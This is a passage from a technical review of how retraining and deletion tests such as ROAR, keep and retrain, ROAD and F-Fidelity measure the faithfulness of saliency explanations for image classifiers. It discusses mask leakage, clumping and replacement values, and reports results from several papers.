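Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which they call keep and retrain (KAR). They kept the highest-scored pixels, replaced the others with the average colour and trained new networks on the modified images. In this test, high accuracy supports the explanation, because a good ranking should preserve the information needed to classify the images.

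The methods that fail ROAR generally pass this test. On ImageNet, a model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches 63.60 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is 67.63 per cent when the top tenth is chosen by gradient, 70.38 with integrated gradients and 71.03 with guided backpropagation. The differences are very large on Birdsnap, where integrated gradients gives 62.64 per cent and random selection gives 37.24.

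SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the best methods under ROAR, do comparatively badly under keep and retrain, so using that test alone would have led to nearly the opposite recommendations. When only the top tenth of ImageNet pixels is kept, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 63.25 per cent accuracy, about the same as random, and VarGrad gives 53.38 per cent, well below random. On the two smaller datasets both methods beat random, but plain SmoothGrad beats them by about 9 or 10 points.

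Removing the top 90 per cent of pixels leaves the bottom tenth, so the two tests together let us compare the top and bottom tenths of the same ranking. For SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, keeping the top tenth gives an accuracy of 64.64 per cent and keeping the bottom tenth gives 65.02 per cent, while keeping a random tenth gives only about 38 per cent. Both ends of the ranking are far more informative than a random selection, as we would expect if pixels with large scores are important whether those scores are positive or negative. The ranking identifies informative pixels but puts half of them at the bottom, where ROAR removes them last.

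This is evidence against reading "worse than random" to mean that the scores contain no information about which pixels matter, because a random ranking could not place such informative pixels at both ends. The scores can still mislead users who assume that the lowest-scored pixels are the least important, which is an easy assumption to make from many heatmaps. They would not mislead someone in this way who already reads a strongly negative score as a sign of importance.

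Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because keep and retrain seemed to separate explanation methods poorly. In the workshop version, the best and worst methods differed by at most 7.08 points when they kept pixels, compared with 59.6 points when they removed them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that this comparison mixes rankings that use the sign of the score with rankings that use only its size. The final ImageNet results support their objection. Among the three base methods, which all use the sign, the spread at the most severe setting is 3.6 points for ROAR and 3.4 for keep and retrain. Nearly all of ROAR's apparent ability to separate methods comes from including the squared and variance-based methods.

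Cai and colleagues also repeated both tests with different networks on three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (photographs in ten classes each). They removed 90 per cent of the pixels and averaged the results of five retrainings. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR on every dataset, so the original finding does not depend on ResNet-50 or on one research group. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after retraining was 79.54 per cent when integrated gradients chose the pixels to remove and 63.34 per cent when they were chosen at random. On STL10 the difference was only about half a point, 60.66 against 60.19.

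Under keep and retrain, integrated gradients beat random on all three datasets, with 98.99 per cent against 78.62 on MNIST, 83.86 against 63.34 on CIFAR-10 and 71.99 against 60.19 on STL10. The plain gradient's result on STL10, 60.42 per cent, was too close to random to count as a success. Cai and colleagues attribute the poor ROAR results to the negatively scored pixels that the test leaves in the image. In one of their examples, the negative pixels in a handwritten 7 form the shape of a 1.

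### Limits, and methods missing from the first comparison

Hooker and colleagues say that ROAR is unsuitable for some models, such as a decision stump, which makes its prediction from a single feature. Suppose two features carry the same information and the stump uses the first. A perfect ranking puts that feature at the top and assigns no importance to the other. After the top feature is removed, the retrained stump uses the other one, and accuracy does not change. A random ranking might remove both features early, which would lower accuracy and make the random ranking appear better than the perfect one.

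The remedy is to recompute the ranking after each retraining, so that the second feature gets a high score once the first is gone. Hooker and colleagues did not do this for their image networks because it would have required too much computation. They also argue that it is unnecessary for linear models and neural networks because these allow every feature to contribute. But a network that can use every feature may not do so, and Cai and colleagues point out that redundancy can leave informative features completely unused.

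The toy experiment has a related limitation. Accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant group has been removed, so a flat curve can mean either that the removed features were useless or that the remaining features carried the same information. Removing several different fractions of the features, up to 90 per cent, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

In the workshop version, Hooker and colleagues also warned against treating integrated gradients or guided backpropagation as representative of all similar methods. The final comparison covers three base methods and their variants, all of which score individual pixels. It omits Grad-CAM, which scores whole regions on a coarse grid, and a reviewer of the paper suspected that this could make a significant difference.

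Later experiments suggest that the reviewer was right. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with eight methods on CIFAR-10, removing five different fractions of the pixels and retraining three times for each. Grad-CAM clearly outperformed most of the others, as did two methods that prune the network separately for each image before computing an explanation. Integrated gradients did poorly even though it satisfies the axioms that motivated it.

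*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found a sharp division between methods on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for the most influential region of an image, did best, with the paper's own method, InputIBA, slightly behind. The paper's explanation was that the top two methods produce smooth maps. Blurring the InputIBA maps brought their results up to about the same level, which supports this explanation.

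Since blurring a map adds no information about the network, part of a method's ROAR result must depend on whether it removes pixels in clumps or as scattered dots. This helps explain Grad-CAM's success and makes the poor results of fine-grained methods harder to interpret. A method may identify the right object but score alternate pixels high and low, so that removing the high-scoring ones leaves a newly trained network plenty of information about the object. Its ranking would be a bad guide to which individual pixels to remove, but a person viewing the heatmap at a normal distance might still see the correct region.

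*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also reports good results, for a variant of integrated gradients. When half the pixels in CIFAR-10 images were removed using this variant and the network was retrained, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than with any other method in the comparison. So at least one variant of a method that failed in 2018 can do well on this test without any change to how the original network was trained.

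Sarpong and Commey consider retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use. The 2019 experiment on pruning used CIFAR-10 for that reason, and Cai and colleagues retrained only part of the network when they moved to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the later successes come from a much easier setting than the ImageNet failures. Finding out whether those successes carry over to ImageNet would require another computationally intensive round of retraining.

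## What a retraining test measures

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network trained on the altered images. The original network is never run on those images, so it has no effect on the result once the experimenter has chosen which pixels to remove. A low accuracy is supposed to show that the explanation found the pixels the original network relied on, but ROAR could be measuring which pixels carry information about the class, whether or not the original network used them. If so, premise 2 of the argument is false for retraining tests.

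### The new network may rely on something else

Hooker and colleagues concede that they test a different model from the original, though one with the same architecture, but they defend the test. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, so the explanation is good. If accuracy doesn't drop, they see two possibilities. Either the removed pixels were useless to the model and the explanation deserves its poor result, or other pixels carry the same information and accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is removed.

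This defence fails if a neural network, like the decision stump, ignores one of two duplicated features. Suppose each example has three features, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. A and B both equal the label, which is +1 or −1, and C is a coin flip with the same two values. The network uses only A. A correct explanation gives A, B and C the scores 1, 0 and 0. An incorrect one gives them ½, ½ and 0, which would be right for a network that averages A and B.

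| Features removed | Retrained accuracy, correct explanation | Retrained accuracy, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 75% | 50% |

Removing one feature always leaves a copy of the label. Removing the top two features under the incorrect explanation deletes both copies, so the new network performs at chance. Under the correct explanation, the experimenter removes A and then, because B and C have equal scores, picks one of them at random for each example. A copy of the label therefore survives half the time, and ROAR favours the incorrect explanation. The sharp fall to 50 per cent shows that A and B are redundant, but not which of them the original network used. It also doesn't show that B was informative to that network, which ignored B completely.

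The same thing could happen with the wolf in the snow. If the network relies on snow, a faithful explanation ranks the snow pixels highest. After the experimenter removes the snow from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise the wolf's face instead and may do nearly as well as the old one. The faithful explanation could even score worse than a random ranking, because random removal takes away parts of the wolf as well as the snow.

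For models that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues suggest solving this problem by blanking out the inputs the model does not use before any retraining. This works in the example because, once B and C are blank, removing A immediately lowers accuracy to 50 per cent. It is easy for a linear model in which the unused features have weights of zero. For a large network, though, we would need to know which pixels it does not use, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

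A partial defence of ROAR is that two networks with the same architecture and training data will probably rely on similar features. This is plausible for the object itself but less so for a shortcut such as snow, because removing the shortcut from the training images prevents the new network from learning it.

### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn to use the positions of the missing pixels as additional cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed how these cues affect the results.

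They give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the experimenter greys it out. The new network can then classify every image by which side is grey. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so a perfect explanation gets the worst possible result.

The general analysis uses mutual information. $I(X;C)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $C$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels the experimenter removed) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

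$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. For example, if there are two equally likely classes and half a bit of information, the best possible accuracy is between 75 and 89 per cent.

On the right, $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the information about the class that the remaining pixel values add for someone who knows the mask. Rong and colleagues argue that the test should measure only this. $I(C;M)$ is the information about the class in the mask alone. $I(C;M \mid x')$ is the information the mask adds for someone who has seen the altered image. They call this last term the mitigator, because it cancels some or all of the mask's information.

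In the left-or-right example, suppose the background is blank, so the remaining pixel values give no information about the class. The mask alone gives the class, which is 1 bit of information. If the experimenter fills the hole with grey, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the mitigator is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the experimenter instead fills the hole with background that matches perfectly, nobody can see where the object was. The mitigator is then 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is the right result for an explanation that found the object.

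Real explanations leak a lot of information in this way. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. On masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 85 per cent for their network trained on complete images. They also trained a small network to identify the pixels they had replaced with the dataset's average colour. It made almost no errors, so the mitigator must be close to zero. The remaining pixel values may contain much of the same information as the mask, so the mask doesn't necessarily account for nearly all of a ROAR result.

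Leakage raises accuracy whichever pixels the experimenter removes. It therefore makes explanations look worse under ROAR and better under keep and retrain, where high accuracy counts as a good result. Rong and colleagues describe a worthless explanation that would get a perfect result under keep and retrain because it removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other.

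Leakage alone could explain why integrated gradients and similar methods fail ROAR but pass keep and retrain. A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage doesn't raise its accuracy in either test. In Hooker and colleagues' results, the Sobel edge filter shows the same pattern, although it doesn't use the network at all. On Birdsnap, keeping the tenth of pixels that the filter ranks highest gives 44.81 per cent accuracy, keeping the lowest-ranked tenth gives 44.33, and keeping a random tenth gives about 38. The bird's outline is probably visible in both of the filter's masks.

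With integrated gradients, the two accuracies are 18 and 16 points higher than with the edge filter, so outlines alone are unlikely to explain them. But integrated gradients masks also depend on the class that the original network predicted, so the new network could be learning that prediction from the masks.

### ROAD: hiding the hole and skipping the retraining

Rong and colleagues tried to make the mask harder to see. Their method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

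$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

This is a reasonable guess because nearby pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, their values become unknowns too, and the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise prevents a network from recognising the filled pixels as exact averages.

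The new filler changed which explanations did best. The table ranks integrated gradients and its variants from best to worst on CIFAR-10, after retraining with up to half the pixels removed.

| Filler | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
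| Noisy linear | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

With the average colour as filler, SmoothGrad ranks worst in one test and best in the other. With the new filler, it ranks best in both, while the two variants that did best by a wide margin on ImageNet rank last. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two tests rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

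Leakage helped keep accuracy high, but probably did not account for most of it. Retrained accuracy was 74.95 per cent when the average colour replaced the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, and 67.52 per cent when the new filler replaced them. The 7.43-point difference is only a rough estimate of the leak, because the new filler doesn't hide the mask perfectly and may also restore some of the picture.

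They then dropped the retraining and ran the original network on the filled images, a procedure they call ROAD (remove and debias). The ranking of the eight methods hardly changed. Its correlation with the ranking from retrained networks was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when they filled the removed pixels with the average colour. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

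This agreement is some evidence that switching to a different network matters less than the duplicated features suggest, at least for comparing methods on CIFAR-10. If the original and retrained networks had relied on very different pixels, we would expect different explanations to do best on each.

The results were weaker on the larger photographs of Food 101. Rankings from retrained and original networks still agreed well, with correlations of 0.81 in both removal orders, but the two removal orders agreed poorly with each other. The new filler raised the correlation between them from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, so ROAD's two rankings of the same methods were practically unrelated. Rong and colleagues attribute this to accuracy curves so close together that small differences change the rankings. They also note that perfect agreement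 may be undesirable, since a method can be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones.

They rank the eight methods against each other but don't compare them with a random ranking. Their results are therefore a reason to distrust ROAR's ordering of the methods, but they don't show whether any method would do better than a random ranking once the leak is reduced.

### Clumps and scattered dots

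ROAR also rewards explanations for removing pixels in clumps. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two rankings that ignore the network completely. One removes scattered pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and got the following accuracies:

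| Pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A rectangle contains no information about what the network relies on, but ROAR would rate it as an excellent explanation. It scores well because a large hole, unlike scattered dots, leaves no pixels in the middle from which the network could infer the missing ones. A rectangle that covers 90 per cent of an image must cover the centre, where the bird usually is.

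At 90 per cent, the rectangle beats scattered pixels by almost 57 points, compared with about 53 for the best method in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets differ and Song and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Still, the shape of the mask can evidently produce differences as large as the largest in the original ROAR results.

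Song and colleagues then tested whether blurring existing explanations would improve their scores. They used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value in an explanation with a weighted average of the values around it. The filter doesn't use the image or the network, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot add information about the network to the explanation.

They made 81 comparisons, one for each combination of three datasets, nine kinds of map and three fractions of pixels removed. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement, and blurring the maps lowered the average accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 under ROAD. So ROAD's less visible filler does not remove the advantage of removing pixels in clumps. A different filter, which replaces each score with the highest score nearby, gave similar counts of 74 and 76. Some of the differences were small.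 The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

This fits the earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, where smoothing the InputIBA maps made them perform as well as the best methods. Song and colleagues also found that, even without added blurring, a straight line relating smoothness to retrained accuracy in ROAR explained between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation across explanation methods. But we can't tell from this correlation how much of a method's success comes from the shape of its masks, because a method that correctly finds the object will also produce a clumped mask.

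### The two-pixel counterexample

Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that ROAR results can improve even when a change removes all the information an explanation contains about the model.

1. Each pixel, $X_1$ and $X_2$, is an independent coin flip with the value 0 or 1. The label is $Y = X_1$, so $X_2$ is useless for predicting it.
2. Another coin flip, $Z$, determines which pixel the explanation calls important. The scores are (2, 1) if $Z = 1$ and (1, 2) if $Z = 2$, so anyone who sees the scores knows $Z$.
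3. ROAR sets the higher-scored pixel to 0. This leaves $(0, X_2)$ half the time and $(X_1, 0)$ the other half. When the new network sees (1, 0), the label must be 1. When it sees (0, 1), it has to guess. When it sees (0, 0), the label is 0 in three cases out of four. Its best possible accuracy is 75 per cent.
4. Now replace the scores $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The sum is always 3, so the new scores are always $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$ and tell us nothing about $Z$.
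5. ROAR now always removes $X_1$ and leaves $(0, X_2)$. The new network can only guess, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the explanation appears to have improved.

The replacement scores work because they happen to rank the useful pixel higher. If we swap the scores, ROAR always removes $X_2$ and accuracy rises to 100 per cent. The example therefore shows only that losing information about the model can improve a ROAR result. The blurring experiments provide the evidence that something similar happens regularly with photographs.

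An explanation's faithfulness also depends on more than how much information it contains. Reversing a perfect ranking produces the worst possible explanation but loses no information, since anyone can reverse it back. Similarly, blurring a noisy map adds no information about the network but might make the map a better guide to which regions matter, so some of the 76 improvements could be genuine. This defence doesn't apply to the random rectangle, which contained no information about the network.

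### What a fall in accuracy still shows

Clumping may therefore explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects, but probably not all of it. In Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap experiment, removing the 10 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest left accuracy at 42.88 per cent, 17 points lower than removing pixels at random. Removing a random rectangle of that size lowered accuracy by only 10 points on CUB-200. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the ranking also helped to locate the bird.

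Clumping also helps explain why the plain gradient and integrated gradients do worse than those methods, but not why they do worse than random pixels, which are about as scattered as pixels can be. Leakage could explain that, as could the negative scores that Cai and colleagues blamed, even if the scores are accurate for the original network.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR results. A better control ranking would also help, such as removing pixels from each photograph using the mask for a different photograph. These masks would be just as clumped and just as likely to cover the centre, so an explanation that outperformed them would have to depend on the particular image.

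One inference from ROAR survives these objections. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the top 30 per cent of pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared applied to guided backpropagation, reached 24.09 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.65 per cent for the original network. If the other 70 per cent of the pixels support only about 24 per cent accuracy, the original network must have used something in the removed pixels. Redundancy and leakage can't create a false result of this kind, because both keep accuracy up. The inference assumes that the retrained network learned nearly everything it could from the remaining pixels. It also applies only to the removed pixels as a group, and the same reasoning would apply to a random rectangle, so it doesn't show that the explanation found those pixels by tracking what the network does.

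When accuracy stays high after retraining, we can conclude much less. The remaining pixels, together with the shape of the removed region, are enough to recognise the object, so the top-ranked pixels aren't indispensable for the task. But the original network may still have relied on them. The poor ROAR results for gradients and integrated gradients therefore don't show that these explanations are unfaithful. Showing that requires running the original network on altered images.

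## What to put in place of a removed feature

Pixel flipping is the oldest test that runs the original network on altered images. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for handwritten digits in pure black and white, where they could flip each pixel to the opposite value and record how the output changed. Samek and colleagues then extended it to colour photographs (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, 2019). The experimenter averages the drops in output over successive removals, as DeYoung and colleagues do with words. The drops should be large if the most important pixels are removed first and small if the least important are. Some researchers also run an insertion test, which starts with an empty image and adds the pixels back (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020).

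A colour pixel has no opposite value, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. A replacement unfamiliar to the model can itself cause errors, as Hooker and colleagues found with grey pixels. But a realistic one may put back the information the experimenter wanted to remove.

### The question each replacement answers

Suppose two pixels are both black (0) in half the training images and both white (1) in the other half. The network outputs the value of the first pixel, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the image to be explained, both pixels are white, and the experimenter removes the first.

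| Replacement for $x_1$ | Resulting image | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 1) | 1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Average grey | (½, 1) | ½ |
| Values from random training images, averaged | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | ½ |
| Value inferred from $x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0 |

All these drops are correct, but they measure different things. The last replacement always produces an image that occurs in training, but it gives a drop of 0 even though the network uses only $x_1$. Replacing $x_1$ with black reveals this dependence, but it produces an image, (0, 1), that never occurs in training. A network with output $x_2$ would make the same predictions on every training image, so the training data don't favor either network. A trained network's output on (0, 1) therefore depends on accidents such as its starting weights.

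The same choice arises for a patch of snow in the wolf photograph. Covering it with a grey square tests how the network responds to a picture with a grey square on it. Blurred snow is still white, so blurring mainly tests whether the network needs the fine detail. Inpainting, in which a second model fills the hole with plausible content, tests whether the patch matters given its surroundings. If the surroundings are snow, the second model will probably add more snow, and the network's output will hardly change even if it relies on snow. Rong and colleagues use a simple form of inpainting in ROAD. Filling the hole with patches sampled from other photographs tests how much the original content matters compared with typical content, but may leave visible seams.

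The choice of a constant colour also matters. *A matter of attitude* (2023) compared the usual gradient map with maps that keep only positive or only negative gradients. The positive maps caused a larger drop than the usual map when pixels were replaced with black, and the negative maps did so when they were replaced with white. We would expect this, since darkening a pixel lowers the score if its gradient is positive and raises it if its gradient is negative. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found no clear justification for treating any common replacement as a good stand-in for a missing region.

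### Deletion tests that disagree with one another

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the choice of replacement changes which explanations look best. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and a Sobel edge filter on all 10,000 test images. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

When the most important pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best if the replacement was the average colour, but SHAP did best if the replacement was random colours. Removing the least important pixels first almost reversed the ranking. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input did worst. Since the edge filter is only a control ranking, its success shows that this version of the test can reward something other than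 faithfulness.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with an average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. The second is that SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input can assign negative scores, so their "least important" pixels are those that supposedly count against the answer. When those pixels were removed first, both methods did worse than random overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images for which the network's confidence was at most 0.8. The network was over 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, which left little room for its output to rise.

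They also used Krippendorff's α to measure how consistently a test ranks the methods from one image to the next. It is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if the order varies as much as it would by chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge filter. Without the edge filter, α was at most 0.13 when random colours replaced the most important pixels first. Some of this variation may be real, because different methods may explain different images better. Even so, an average score is little help in deciding which explanation to trust for a particular picture.

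Another test in the same experiment removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops with the scores. Its results had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with those from removing 100 pixels, depending on the method. This disagreement is less worrying, because a score that describes single removals well can still describe joint removals badly. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and present their results only as an illustration that deletion tests can be unreliable.

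### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues tested how distribution shift affects an image classifier by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and showing the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions mostly had nothing to do with its content. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first.

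They compared this network with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so the experimenter can leave some out without needing a replacement value. ViT-S mostly kept its original answer when large parts of the image were missing. When the answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old.

Jain and colleagues then ran a deletion test on LIME explanations. For each network, they removed the top patches from each of four rankings: LIME applied to that network, LIME applied to a copy trained from different starting weights, LIME applied to the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed the predictions most, followed by its copy's explanation, while the ResNet's explanation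 and the random ranking had little effect.

The test could not have detected a success for LIME on the ResNet, because black squares ruin the predictions wherever they are, so the poor result is not evidence that LIME failed. But LIME has a separate problem, because the user has to choose a colour for the regions it covers up. When Jain and colleagues produced explanations with eight different colours, the top-ranked regions for the ResNet agreed barely more between colours than random selections would. An explanation that depends so heavily on an arbitrary colour can't be a good general account of which regions matter.

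Jain and colleagues had not trained ViT-S on images with missing patches, so the ViT-S result is a counterexample to any claim that all post-hoc explanations fail under standard training. The test is fairly easy for LIME, though, because both the explanation and the test drop tokens. The result also doesn't show how gradient methods would do.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks with half the patches of each training image removed at random. The ResNet's own LIME explanation then beat the other three, while the results for ViT-S changed little. Unlike the masks in ROAR, random masks can't leak the class, and researchers can test any number of explanations on one retrained network.

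### One missing patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) used this idea in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* to compare 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. They divided each image into 16 patches and gave the network further training in which half the images had one random patch missing. During the test they removed each patch in turn, so the network saw only the kinds of image it had been tuned on. If $a_{n,m}$ is the sum of the attribution scores in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $\Delta_{n,m}$ is the drop in the raw score for the correct class when that patch is removed, the result for a method is

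$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(\Delta_{n,1},\dots,\Delta_{n,16})\big)$$

where $r$ is the rank correlation. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0 on average.

Integrated gradients with a "uniform" baseline image instead of an all-zero one scored 0.255, the highest of any post-hoc method for a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and the absolute gradient 0.127. Nearly every method beat a random ranking, but not by much. Even this margin may overstate how well the methods work, because Hesse and colleagues don't report scores for an edge filter or a map that always favours the centre of the picture, either of which might also score above zero.

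Interactions between patches can't explain the low scores, because the test removes only one patch at a time. Occlusion with the same patches and replacement would therefore get a perfect score. Unfamiliar inputs don't seem to explain the low scores either. Hesse and colleagues also ran the test on the original ResNet-50, without the extra training. If unfamiliar inputs had been lowering the scores, the extra training should have raised them, but it lowered them for 17 of the 19 methods compared this way. Grad-CAM, for example, fell from 0.342 to 0.236. This may be because the network with extra training is less affected by a missing patch, so the patches differ less in their effect and are harder to rank.

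The choice of replacement mattered much less in Hesse and colleagues' experiment than in Tomsett and colleagues'. When Hesse and colleagues tuned and tested the network with random values instead of zeros, the resulting ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from zeros. With blur, the correlation was 0.96.

Tuning changes the network being explained, though apparently not by much. Accuracy on complete images rose from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. The probability given to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and another architecture, VGG-16. I think this is the best image evidence so far for Adebayo's claim, but it supports the conclusion that the popular explanations are weak, not that they are worthless.

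It also offers some evidence about network size, which the earlier image experiments hardly varied. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most also fell in wider networks. This fits the idea that larger networks are harder to explain, but scores may also have fallen because larger networks depend less on any single patch. Removing the most damaging patch lowered the tuned ResNet-18's accuracy by about 27 points and the ResNet-152's by about 21.

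### Removing many pixels, but not too many

A test of single patches cannot show whether an explanation describes joint removals well. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) designed *F-Fidelity* for that purpose. They make a copy of the network and train it further on images from which they have randomly removed up to a fraction $\beta$ of the pixels. During the test they never remove more than that fraction. From the $s$ highest-scored pixels of an image with $d$ pixels, they remove a random selection, which makes up a proportion

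$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

of the $s$ pixels, where $\alpha$ is a proportion chosen in advance. The result is the fall in accuracy, averaged over several random selections.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 100 matter equally and the rest hardly at all, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The test removes 20 of the top 40 pixels, or 50 of the top 100, and all of these are important. For the top 200 it still removes only 50, because $\beta$ caps removal at 5% of the image, and on average only 25 of these are important. The effect is largest at $s = 100$, the true number of important pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove this more generally, assuming that the explanation ranks the pixels by their exact Shapley values and that the tuned network handles the removals properly. If the ranking is wrong, the peak can't show the true number of important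 pixels.

To check the test itself, they took a SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM explanation of a ResNet and added increasing amounts of random noise, which gave six versions in a known order of quality, from clean to very noisy. A good test should rank the cleaner versions higher. The table gives the rank correlation between the true order and the order each test produced when the most important pixels were removed first. The signs are reversed from the published ones, so 1 means the test recovered the true order and −1 means it got the order backwards.

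| Explanation and dataset | Plain deletion | ROAR | Limited removal, no tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plain deletion and ROAR both gave better scores to noisier Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100. For plain deletion, this may be because noise scatters the removed pixels, and scattered holes can disrupt an untuned network more than one compact hole. ROAR's result is harder to explain, because Song and colleagues found that ROAR gives better scores to clumped masks, so breaking up the clumps should have made the scores worse. Perhaps the noise also reduced how much information the masks leak about the class.

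Removing fewer pixels was enough to recover the order perfectly in three of the four cases, without any tuning. It takes much less computation than training another network, so it seems a sensible first step. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, all four tests recovered the right order.

These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect noise added to one explanation, but not that it can choose correctly between two different methods, whose errors may not look like noise. They also suggest that SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM maps contain information about which pixels matter to the tuned network, since adding noise would not make a worthless map worse. Zheng and colleagues found that plain deletion did about as well on text classifiers, so F-Fidelity's extra steps were much less necessary there.

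### Which methods do well

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the test, even for the same architecture and dataset. Hesse and colleagues ran three tests on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Higher scores are better in all three, but the scores in the first column are on a different scale.

| Method | Many removals, original network | One patch, original network | One patch, tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
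| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
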